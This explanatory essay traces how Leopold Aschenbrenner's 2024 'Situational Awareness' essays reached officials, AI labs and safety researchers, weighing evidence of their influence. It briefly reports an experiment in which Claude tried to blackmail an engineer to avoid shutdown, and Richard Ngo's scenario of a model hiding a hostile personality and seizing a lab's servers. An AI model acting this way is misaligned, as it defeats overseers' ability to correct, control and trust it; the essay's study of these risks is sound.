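# How the 2024 "Situational Awareness" essays influenced Washington and the AI industry

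## What the essays argued and what counts as influence

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Published online on 4 June 2024, the 165-page series forecasts that AI could match expert human workers by 2027, with far more powerful systems to follow within a few years. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States had to build such systems before China, and he expected the US government to end up in charge of the effort. Investors, AI researchers and officials in Washington read the essays, but people disagree about how much influence they had. Some hold that the essays pushed American policy towards a race with China. Others think Aschenbrenner expressed beliefs that were already common, or that Washington adopted his slogans but not his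 programme.

### The author and the publication

Aschenbrenner, the German-born son of two doctors, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. Sharon Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025), a profile in Fortune magazine, recounts his path to OpenAI. At 17 he won a grant from the economist Tyler Cowen. He co-founded Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, and then joined the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange and the charity both collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

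OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. A spokesperson said the security concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the real cause was a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient".

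The essays came out two months later, along with a four-hour interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In the interview, Aschenbrenner gave his side of the firing and talked about how much money investors could make if he was right. He was launching a hedge fund based on the same ideas. Goldman likens his aim to that of the "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. The essays' title suggests a similar aim. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, explains that in military and business use, situational awareness means understanding one's surroundings well enough to make good plans. Aschenbrenner thought that a few hundred people had this awareness of AI, most of them in San Francisco and in the AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models.

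Aschenbrenner said he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". His acknowledgements include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, and the researcher Carl Shulman. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described the essays as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations. This narrows the question of influence a little, because the people in the labs whose ideas Aschenbrenner used can hardly have learned those ideas from his essays, whereas a Senate aide might have.

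### The argument in brief

The argument begins with compute, the computing power from chips and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute behind leading models was growing about threefold a year. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute, were adding roughly another threefold a year. Together, these trends would produce about a 10,000-fold gain over four years. Because he thought even larger investments were plausible, his best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 was closer to 100,000-fold, within a range from a thousand to a million. A 100,000-fold gain is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected a third kind of gain from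 "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools, memory and time to work on a problem, so that a chatbot becomes more like a colleague.

Aschenbrenner thought these together made artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible." AGI is AI that can do the range of cognitive work people do at least as well as they do. Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), a critical reply to the essays, uses nearly the same definition. Aschenbrenner's own, more specific test was a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He chose that job because the next step in his argument depends on automating only that one.

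In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that once AI can do AI research, a lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers on the chips he expected to exist by then. They might make ten years of progress in algorithms in one year or less. He considered several obstacles and concluded that they would slow this process but not stop it. The most serious was that researchers, human or AI, need scarce compute for their experiments. He expected the process to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, by about 2030.

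*The Free World Must Prevail* turns to military power, using the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent systems doing weapons research could create a similar lead in a year or two, and that the leading side might even be able to disable its rival's nuclear weapons. He did not take American victory for granted, because China builds power plants much faster than the United States does and its spies could steal the algorithms.

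Aschenbrenner's second reason for wanting a lead was that it would allow time for a pause. Controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem, and whoever builds it may need to stop for six months at a critical moment. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

In the last step of his argument, Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over. He did not believe that a start-up could keep such a system safe from Chinese intelligence, or that a chief executive should command it, and he thought officials would come to agree. He admitted in *Parting Thoughts* that he had "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong, and offered it as the most likely of many scenarios.

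The essays combine two ways of talking about AI. The race framing describes AI development as a contest that the United States must win against China. The compute-buildout framing treats data centres, chips and power plants for AI as a national priority. Aschenbrenner connected the two because he wanted the data centres in the United States, where no rival could seize them or steal from them. But a politician can want data centres for jobs and growth and have no view on superintelligence, and a government can race China by restricting chip exports without building data centres. Evidence that officials adopted one framing is therefore weak evidence that they adopted the other.

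### What he predicted and what he wanted

The essays mix predictions with demands, sometimes in a single clause. Aschenbrenner wrote that the shortage of electricity "can, must, and will be solved". The programme has seven items once it is separated from the predictions.

1. Locked-down labs (both, mainly a recommendation). In *Lock Down the Labs* he urged companies to raise their security at once to the standard of a secretive trading firm. After that would come measures possible only with government help: data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in rooms designed for classified material, and security clearances. The forecast was that labs would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the government would eventually demand a crackdown.

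2. Very large clusters, built in the United States (the size a forecast, the place a recommendation). A cluster is a mass of linked chips that can train a single model. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* has the largest one drawing about 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030, by which time it would cost over $1 trillion and need more than a fifth of current US electricity production. Total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Aschenbrenner wanted these clusters in America or in closely allied democracies, and above all outside the Middle Eastern autocracies that were offering cheap power and money.

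3. A fast power buildout (both). US electricity generation had grown by barely 5 per cent in a decade, and he forecast growth of tens of per cent by 2030. His preferred means was natural gas. Failing that, he recommended broad deregulation, with exemptions from federal environmental review, easier permits for transmission lines and the use of federal powers to free up land.

4. A coalition of democracies (both). He predicted that one would form and sketched two circles for it. The inner circle would resemble the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and would take in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies. Countries in the outer circle, dictatorships included, would get a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up superintelligence projects of their own.

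5. The Project by 2027 or 2028 (both, whatever he said about it). This is his name for a government-led AGI programme. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. It could stop short of nationalisation and look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *The Project* he called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". The same essay has a section headed "Why The Project is the only way", and in it he wrote that if the programme was coming anyway, "earlier seems better".

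6. Labs working with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies (a recommendation). He called this a duty of American companies.

7. A lead spent partly on safety, then a settlement with China (a recommendation). He thought an early arms-control treaty "fanciful". Once America was clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

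Judging the essays' influence requires separating their recommendations from their forecasts. If a government does something a writer recommended, he may have influenced the decision, but if he said it would happen regardless, the natural reading is that he forecast well. Aschenbrenner held that the Project was inevitable, but that when it would start, which allies would join and whether the people running it would be competent were still open. If he was right, the essays could have changed those three things and not much else.

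### Three grades of influence

A text can have three levels of influence. Exposure means that people read it. Adoption means that they take up its words or proposals. A counterfactual effect means that they act differently than they would have without it. People often treat evidence of a lower level as proof of a higher one.

In a hypothetical town, an engineer publishes a pamphlet warning that the old bridge will fail within three years and calling for a weight limit now and a new bridge soon. Every member of the town council reads it, which is exposure. The mayor starts talking about "the three-year bridge" and the council copies her weight limit into a by-law, which is adoption. In the autumn the council votes to fund a new bridge. Whether she caused that vote depends on how the council would have voted without the pamphlet, which nobody can observe. Her effect was large if the council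 would otherwise have delayed for years. But perhaps the treasurer had begun putting money aside the winter before, and the town would have had its bridge without her, although she still changed the mayor's vocabulary and the rules for lorries.

The second case is hard to tell from the first because the pamphlet and the vote share a cause, the cracks that worried both the engineer and the council. Suppose, for illustration, that the pamphlet raised the chance of the council voting for the bridge from 80 to 85 per cent. Among 100 such towns, 85 would build, but 80 would have built anyway, so the engineer made the difference in five. If the chance had risen to 85 per cent from 10, she would have made the difference in 75. In either case, a visitor to a town that built would find a much-read pamphlet followed by a new bridge, and would probably credit the engineer.

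There is also a selection problem. Long essays about AI risk appear every year, as Goldman points out, and most are forgotten after a short debate among specialists. The ones that spread tend to be those whose readers were already half persuaded, so many of the texts people later remember as turning points will have appeared just after opinion shifted. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that even if Aschenbrenner had details wrong, "the timing was perfect". Good timing is a good explanation of why so many people read the essays, but it is evidence against the idea that the essays changed what those people did.

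Aschenbrenner's essays describe government and industry activity that began before he published them in June 2024 and so cannot be credited to them. He called 2023 the year of "AI wakeup" and mentioned Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He praised the American export controls on AI chips, which were already in force. He also cited Amazon's purchase of a data-centre campus beside a nuclear plant, and press reports from that spring that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028.

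Good timing can also make a real effect hard to see. An official who already agreed with Aschenbrenner might have used the essays to persuade a superior, bringing a decision forward from 2027 to 2026. By Aschenbrenner's standard that would matter a lot, because he thought a couple of years of extra preparation could decide whether the Project was competent or chaotic.

The seven items on the list differ in how easily someone could arrive at them without reading the essays. Many people could decide independently that America should beat China or build more power plants. They are much less likely to think independently of merging the leading labs under a government programme, moving their researchers into classified facilities or copying the Quebec Agreement. If officials took up one of those ideas after June 2024, that would be better evidence of influence than many speeches about beating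 China.

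## How the essays reached officials and national-security staff

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner during two years at OpenAI, was an early reader of the essays. He told Goldman that his first thought on seeing them was "Oh man, another one," but after reading them he had the sense that "some general or national security person" would read them too and conclude that they called for action. In a blog post, he called the collection one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read, though he later worried about how such readers would use it.

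Aaronson was predicting what other people would read. The best confirmation would be an official saying on the record that they read the essays. A policy document that cites them would also be good evidence, because whoever wrote it must at least have known of them. Most of the published evidence about serving officials consists of anonymous or second-hand reports, which are much weaker because nobody can check them.

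### The summer of 2024

In June 2024 Axios, a news company based just outside Washington, published a ten-point summary of the 165 pages of essays. Three of the points concerned national defence: American labs would soon leak key breakthroughs to China, which the security establishment would come to regret more than anything else in the decade; superintelligence would be the country's most important defence project; and there was "no crack team" in charge of it. Axios added a "reality check" that Aschenbrenner, as an AI investor, had an interest in the matter and that most experts did not expect AGI to grow out of chatbots. Anyone in government who learned of the essays from the summary would have learned of these doubts too. Officials could easily have heard of the essays this way, but the summary doesn't identify any who did.

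*The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter essay from the following week, focused on Aschenbrenner's political assumptions, which its author found more interesting than his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. The author thought the forecast was almost certainly wrong. Trillion-dollar data centres would need permits, environmental approval and tolerance from antitrust regulators. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that by about 2027 the promise of AI would be so obvious that America's polarised politics would stop obstructing such projects, which the author called a "political singularity" as fantastical as the technological one.

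The same author also found Aschenbrenner's fear of China oddly conventional for someone who expected the world to become unrecognisable within years. The author asked why superintelligent machines that thought in ways alien to us would serve one country's interests over another's. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly because it would give more time to solve the problem of controlling such machines. That answer is reasonable if the extra time is enough, but his critic doubted that the problem could be solved at all.

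On 2 August 2024 Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, published a longer critique by Kannegieter, who raised four technical objections. He addressed it to "policymakers and researchers asked to assess the argument", so he evidently assumed that people in government were weighing the essays, although he named none.

- GPT-4 was not comparable to a smart high-school student. A teenager can learn to drive and will not invent court cases for a legal brief.
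- Language models matched patterns and did not reason. A model trained on the statement "A is B" could not reliably infer that B is A. GPT-4 never got above 10 per cent accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that use no language, the best model scored 43 per cent in July 2024 and people averaged 84.
- The labs could run short of good training data. One median estimate had high-quality public data running out by 2028, and a great deal of expert knowledge has never been written down anywhere.
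- Models made things up. An AI researcher that built new work on its own fabrications would soon be useless, yet Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination" once in 165 pages.

These objections described the models of mid-2024, and progress since then has made many of them out of date. Kannegieter's warning to the security community has held up better. "Selling false existential stakes to national security interests is dangerous", he wrote, because leaders who think a contest for survival will be decided within a few years can justify almost anything to win it. He cited the red scares of the Cold War and the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would cause its neighbours to fall too, which he blamed for American support of Latin American coups and for the Vietnam War.

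This part of Kannegieter's argument depends on when AGI arrives. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating their own work by 2060, though he acknowledged complaints that it might have drawn the wrong respondents. He argued that even if AGI came only ten years later than Aschenbrenner thought, there would be a decade for safety research and building trust between governments. Nationalising the labs or restricting foreign researchers would then be a needless mistake, and would slow the work most likely to make AI safe. But he allowed that such steps might be necessary if the threat was three years away. A security official who trusted Aschenbrenner's dates could therefore accept most of Kannegieter's reasoning about policy and still side with Aschenbrenner.

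### Ivanka Trump's post

The best-known reader on record is Ivanka Trump, who shared the essays on social media in September 2024 and, as Goldman reports, praised them. She had been an adviser in her father's White House during his first term, but when she posted, she held no office and he was a candidate. Her post does not show that Donald Trump or anyone on his campaign had opened the essays, though its audience probably included some people who would work in the next administration.

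The essays had reached specialists before her post. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter essay written just after it, said they had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". The "bubble" presumably means think-tank researchers, advocates and some congressional staff, a group that only partly overlaps with government. *Panda vs. Eagle* accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but rejected his conclusion, arguing that the United States would do better to cooperate with China.

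### The Gladstone study

The clearest example of a policy text that cites the essays is the study *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), which examines how the US government might run a national programme to build superintelligence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the security risks of advanced AI. They wrote that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published his essays.

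The Harrises spent 12 months on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special-forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives from the leading AI labs, people who had run cyber operations for governments, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. They toured large data centres with the former special-forces operators to see how well the sites were protected. They also asked dozens of congressional offices which proposals politicians would consider acceptable and how far opinion would have to move. Many interviewees are anonymous and some passages are blacked out in the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of what the Harrises heard.

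The Harrises' research gives them some standing to judge what Washington was discussing in the year after the essays. But they present their remark about the mainstream as background, not as a finding from the interviews. They do not report how many congressional offices had heard of Aschenbrenner, or whether anyone there had raised the idea of a national project before June 2024. The passage links to the essays, Ivanka Trump's post, and a congressional commission's report recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI. Treating her post and the Harrises' remark as separate signs of influence may therefore count the post twice.

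The Harrises date their interest in the subject to 2020, four years before the essays, and to conversations with friends at OpenAI. Between 2022 and early 2024 they investigated security at the leading labs. Their report of March 2024, three months before the essays, included whistleblowers' complaints that foreign states were stealing the labs' models. Their later study also seems to have started before the essays, since counting back 12 months from April 2025 gives April 2024. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that, after some shock, proposals as extreme as nationalising AI research would reach the president's desk, and they wrote that others expected this too. The later study is therefore good evidence that people who advise the government knew the essays and thought them important, but poor evidence that the essays changed what those people worked on.

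Staff in the offices the Harrises visited could have become more worried about AGI between August 2024 and February 2025 simply by following what the models could do. In August, Kannegieter cited language models' failure to make simple adjustments to code as a reason to doubt that they could reason. Lab employees told the Harrises that by February AI was writing as much as half of their lab's code, and that they expected it to write three quarters by the end of the year.

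### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI and China that several commentators saw as a sign that Congress had begun to take AGI seriously. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody mentioned Aschenbrenner or his essays during the 100-minute session.

No one mentioned *AI 2027* either, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 while the United States and China race each other. *AI 2027* overlaps so much with "Situational Awareness" that a politician worried about a race to superintelligence in the summer of 2025 could have got that worry from either text, or from someone who had read one of them.

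Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told members that "powerful AI" could be buildable by "late 2026 or early 2027", and he repeated the forecast when they asked about state laws and safety tests. His written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) says this would be a major advance on existing systems, something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Aschenbrenner had also named 2027, but Clark was giving his company's forecast and credited nobody else with it.

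The other two witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Mahnken said it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the technology would develop. Beall divided the contest with China into an ordinary race for commercial and military advantage and a race to superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", since any country might lose control of what it built. He attributed the expectation that very advanced AI would arrive soon to a "San Francisco consensus". Beall had helped found Gladstone AI, so Aschenbrenner's ideas could have reached the hearing through him, though the Harrises' history shows that people around that firm held similar views before the essays existed.

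Members were fairly open about their sources. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played what he said was a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter about an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii drew on Beall's testimony to ask about losing control of superintelligence, and on Anthropic's chief executive to ask about taxing AI companies. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts quoted his own article warning against losing an AI arms race, which came out two years earlier, a year before the essays.

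One member of Congress seems to have repeated a company's wording almost exactly. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, warned that the Chinese firm Zhipu meant to "lock in Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* noted that OpenAI's global affairs team published a piece the same week arguing that Zhipu was helping the Chinese Communist Party "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before US or European rivals can". Either Nunn's office had OpenAI's text or both drew on a common source. No passage in the transcript follows Aschenbrenner's wording as closely.

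Some of the ideas are close to Aschenbrenner's. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", but said that government could not do this alone and praised a $500 billion private investment plan. Torres asked whether the comparison was a good one, and Clark replied that it was partly misleading because private companies had built the leading systems. But Clark thought that the chips and energy for the most powerful systems should be in the United States, under its full security protection. Nobody proposed merging the labs, moving their researchers to a secure site or reviving the Quebec Agreement, which were the most distinctive parts of Aschenbrenner's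 programme.

Torres also compared energy supplies, as Aschenbrenner had. He said China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50. Aschenbrenner had used China's lead in building power plants to argue for natural gas and deregulation, while Torres used it to defend tax credits for clean energy.

The exchange closest to the essays' argument was about AI systems that do AI research. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development, and asked where the United States should draw a red line for China. Beall put the line at the point where a system can build its own successors. Clark said nobody would want the next AI to be designed by one that occasionally tries to blackmail people. Moran did not say where he had learned of the idea that AI could do its own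 research. Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence depends on it, but so does the story in *AI 2027*, and the idea is decades older than both.

Politicians seldom cite what they read, and staff write many of their questions. The hearing transcript might have been much the same even if half the staff had read the essays, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that they hadn't. It is better evidence that the members hadn't adopted the essays' ideas. They had an hour and forty minutes to talk about beating China to superintelligence, but they drew on Anthropic, OpenAI and the press, and asked for nothing that only Aschenbrenner had proposed.

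Observers disagreed about how much the hearing mattered. Transformer credited lawmakers with "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". The phrase may allude to the essays, but the newsletter did not credit them with the change. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary based on the video of the hearing, praised some of the questions but described most of the session as orchestrated talk of democracy against authoritarianism. If the change did come within months, as Transformer thought, *AI 2027* or the progress of the models could explain it at least as well as the essays, which were by then a year old.

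### Reports of private circulation

The most direct claim about officials came in October 2025, when Goldman wrote in Fortune that policymakers and national-security officials had passed the essays around like a juicy classified assessment. She also reported that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, who treated him as "a kind of prophet of the AI age". She named no officials or agencies and gave no dates. She said she interviewed friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner's, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders. Aschenbrenner declined to comment. She did not mention speaking to officials, so her account of the essays' success in Washington may have come from people in California.

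Goldman may well be right. The essays were free to read, the press summarised them within days, and advisers such as the Harrises thought them important, so it would be surprising if no one at the Pentagon or the National Security Council had read them. Officials there also have good reasons not to discuss their reading with reporters. But the anonymous claims don't show how many officials read the essays, how senior they were or whether they were persuaded. Goldman's description would fit a few aides forwarding a link about as well as a briefing for the national security adviser.

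Meetings between members of Congress and people from the AI industry sometimes become public. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting where Clark had told members about feeding his diary to Claude, and Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again". Goldman's account of Aschenbrenner's talks with policymakers has no such details.

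## How AI labs and safety researchers took the essays

Some OpenAI employees heard parts of Aschenbrenner's argument before he published the essays in June. One former employee told Goldman that they first became aware of him through a talk he gave at a company-wide meeting, where he previewed themes that later appeared in the essays. The employee remembered him as "a bit abrasive". Goldman does not report what the rest of the audience thought.

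### What the labs already believed

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's and discussed the essays with him. Douglas told Goldman that they put into words what many AI researchers had felt. He said most of his colleagues concentrated on the incremental progress of each new model, whereas Aschenbrenner was willing to "really bet on the exponential" and ask where it would lead.

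An AI governance expert who also knows Aschenbrenner, quoted anonymously by Goldman, called the essays "a big achievement" but said he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well.

These accounts are similar but imply different amounts of influence. If Douglas is right, researchers had a hunch they had not followed to its conclusion, and seeing it written down might have changed what they planned for. If the governance expert is right, researchers had already reached the conclusion, and the essays mainly gave them something to send to people outside the labs. Neither mentioned a researcher who did anything differently after reading the essays.

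Reactions from June 2024 to what the essays said about the technology fit the governance expert's account better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, collected many of them in *The Leopold Model* (2024). Tamay Besiroglu, who had spent much of the previous year researching the trends in compute and algorithms, was pleased to see someone interpret them as he did. He and Aschenbrenner had compared notes, and their odds for 2027 were similar. A researcher known as Davidad redid the calculation with other published growth rates and got the second quarter of 2028 instead of the end of 2027, a difference he treated as a joke. His own median was 2031. Another reader observed that people had mostly discussed this kind of material in private.

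The labs may also have influenced Aschenbrenner. One commentator recalled being shocked by how long Aschenbrenner's timelines were in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and he joined OpenAI. Mowshowitz suspected that by 2024 Aschenbrenner was simply reflecting the consensus at the major labs. But many people outside the labs shortened their forecasts in the same period because the models had improved so much, so his time at OpenAI may not be why his timelines shortened.

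James Payor, another commentator, was glad that the essays put what he called the "OpenAI/Microsoft/Anthropic playbook" on the public record, though he distrusted Aschenbrenner's motives. Mowshowitz agreed only in part. He thought the forecasts of progress and most of the section on controlling AI were the labs' playbook, but that other parts described things the companies would prefer to avoid. A government takeover of their research is probably one of them.

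Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI colleague of Aschenbrenner's, wrote that a reckless race between China and the United States was "far less inevitable" than the essays made it seem. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner that his concerns about Chinese espionage were "racist". That rebuke may have come from one person, but it suggests that Aschenbrenner's views on China were not widely accepted at the company.

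### The quarrel among safety researchers

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction had more at stake in the essays than most readers, because Aschenbrenner had come from their circles. Some agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had found a larger audience.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, credited Aschenbrenner with getting three important things right: superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away rather than 50, mistakes with it could kill everyone, and the labs were not taking the main risks seriously. He also valued Aschenbrenner's candour, since people writing publicly about the subject nearly always softened it. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea wished that funders of safety research would take the 2027 date seriously, spend faster and accept more risk. Mowshowitz strongly supported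 the demand for better security at the labs, which he thought necessary whether or not AGI was close.

They disagreed most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Aschenbrenner proposed using part of an American lead to work on this problem, with AI systems doing much of the research. The plan's success depends on how much a few extra months or years would help.

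Mowshowitz gave rough estimates, which he said he held lightly. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that alignment was an ordinary engineering problem, which is how he read Aschenbrenner's view. He gave developers with little time to spare perhaps a 10 per cent chance of solving it, and developers with several extra years and very large resources perhaps 40 per cent. By these estimates, a long lead greatly improves the odds, but developers who have one are still more likely to fail than succeed. They would also have to pause development to use the lead. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody would know in advance which model would be the dangerous one, and that a pause would probably work only once.

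Ngo questioned whether AI models could be trusted to do AI research. In a scenario he wrote as a reply to Aschenbrenner, a model develops a second, hostile personality during training and hides it. The lab then has the model write code for the lab's research, as Aschenbrenner expected labs to do. Once the model has access to the company's servers, it has many ways to gain control, and people may keep deploying it everywhere without knowing anything is wrong. In that case, the hostile model would spend a two-year lead working on the lab's most sensitive problem.

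Bensinger therefore opposed a race and called for an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans until the science had changed radically. As a first step, governments could confine the most advanced development to a few monitored computing clusters, so that a halt would at least be possible. A MIRI employee wrote in *Situational Awareness Summarized* that this response was representative of the institute's view.

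Aschenbrenner argued that China would never agree to such a proposal, and that any agreement would collapse because cheating would be too easy. His critics replied that talk of an inevitable race could help cause one, a point *Against Aschenbrenner* argued at length. Mowshowitz was more hopeful about cooperation than Aschenbrenner, but admitted that better plans were hard to find. He wrote that if Bensinger and Aschenbrenner were each right that the other's plan was impractical, and there was no third option, "then we probably all die".

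The hedge fund made the quarrel personal. Many safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution and regulation into a sales pitch to investors. A former governance researcher at OpenAI told Goldman that some people who were very worried about extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher said that Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the danger was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous".

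A former strategist in the effective altruism movement thought Aschenbrenner's fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, was so large that it was providing meaningful capital to the AI industry. Effective altruists often admire people who make money in order to give it away, which might excuse a smaller investor who profited from talk of an arms race.

"Sold out" implies that Aschenbrenner once agreed with these critics and changed his position for money. Some evidence counts against that. In April 2024, two months before the essays, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described him as a political opponent of the institute from his time at Bankman-Fried's charity, and as "not of my people", though he added that he had no reason to think Aschenbrenner had done anything shady. So Aschenbrenner disagreed with the most pessimistic wing of the movement before he had a fund to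 promote. A commenter on *The Leopold Model* also noted that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed its exit documents, and that he refused. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful fund could earn him far more.

Mowshowitz, who sent Aschenbrenner a draft of his critique and discussed it with him, concluded that Aschenbrenner meant what he wrote and that their positions were closer than he had realised. But he thought the essays somewhat overdid the patriotism, and that Aschenbrenner wanted to excite investors and win over people in national security. Douglas defended the fund as a "theory of change", arguing that Aschenbrenner would earn a credible voice in finance by staking his own money.

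The critics' better argument does not depend on Aschenbrenner's motives. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of his stoking a race with China or raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". He could do both sincerely, and if the critics are right about alignment, his sincerity would not make the race any safer.

### How the companies talked about China and regulation

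Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to the Senate in May 2023 and May 2025, about a year before and a year after the essays. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's comparison of the two appearances. In 2023 Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" from developers who broke safety standards. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told senators. In 2025 he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

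His written statement for the second hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is mostly about growth. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, and that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He did say that AGI had to be safe to reach its potential, but he asked for no safety rules. He argued that an American-led AI built on democratic values had to prevail over an authoritarian one. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, citing the Stargate Project, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that he had announced with Trump that January.

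Altman's statement shared several themes with Aschenbrenner's essays: AGI within a few years, a contest between democracies and autocracies, and an enormous construction programme. But Altman never named China in the statement, and he left out the recommendations that would have burdened his company most, which were protecting models from foreign spies and putting AGI under government control. Aschenbrenner also wanted to keep the labs' discoveries secret, whereas Altman told the committee that OpenAI wanted to release "very capable models" as open source.

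OpenAI had been more direct about China two months earlier, in March 2025, when the companies sent the government their proposals for its AI Action Plan, a statement of national AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". If Mowshowitz's story about the "racist" rebuke is accurate, OpenAI was now telling the government something close to what it had rebuked Aschenbrenner for saying inside the company.

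Abiri attributes this sort of language to self-interest, arguing that companies prefer freedom to accountability and that the fear of losing to China gives politicians a patriotic reason to grant them that freedom. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) makes a similar case from the left, calling the story of a struggle with China a convenient shield against efforts to rein in the industry.

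There is good evidence that OpenAI disliked some regulation well before the essays. On 25 May 2023, the same month as Altman's first testimony, Reuters reported that the company might leave the European Union if its rules proved too strict, according to Abiri. Altman's support for licensing was therefore selective even then. A licensing agency might have suited a market leader, since smaller rivals would have found it harder to comply.

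The 2024 election fits the timing of Altman's change in message much better than self-interest alone, since OpenAI was already a business in 2023. Within days of taking office, Trump issued an order on American leadership in AI, and in February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. By the week of Altman's second appearance, House Republicans were trying to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

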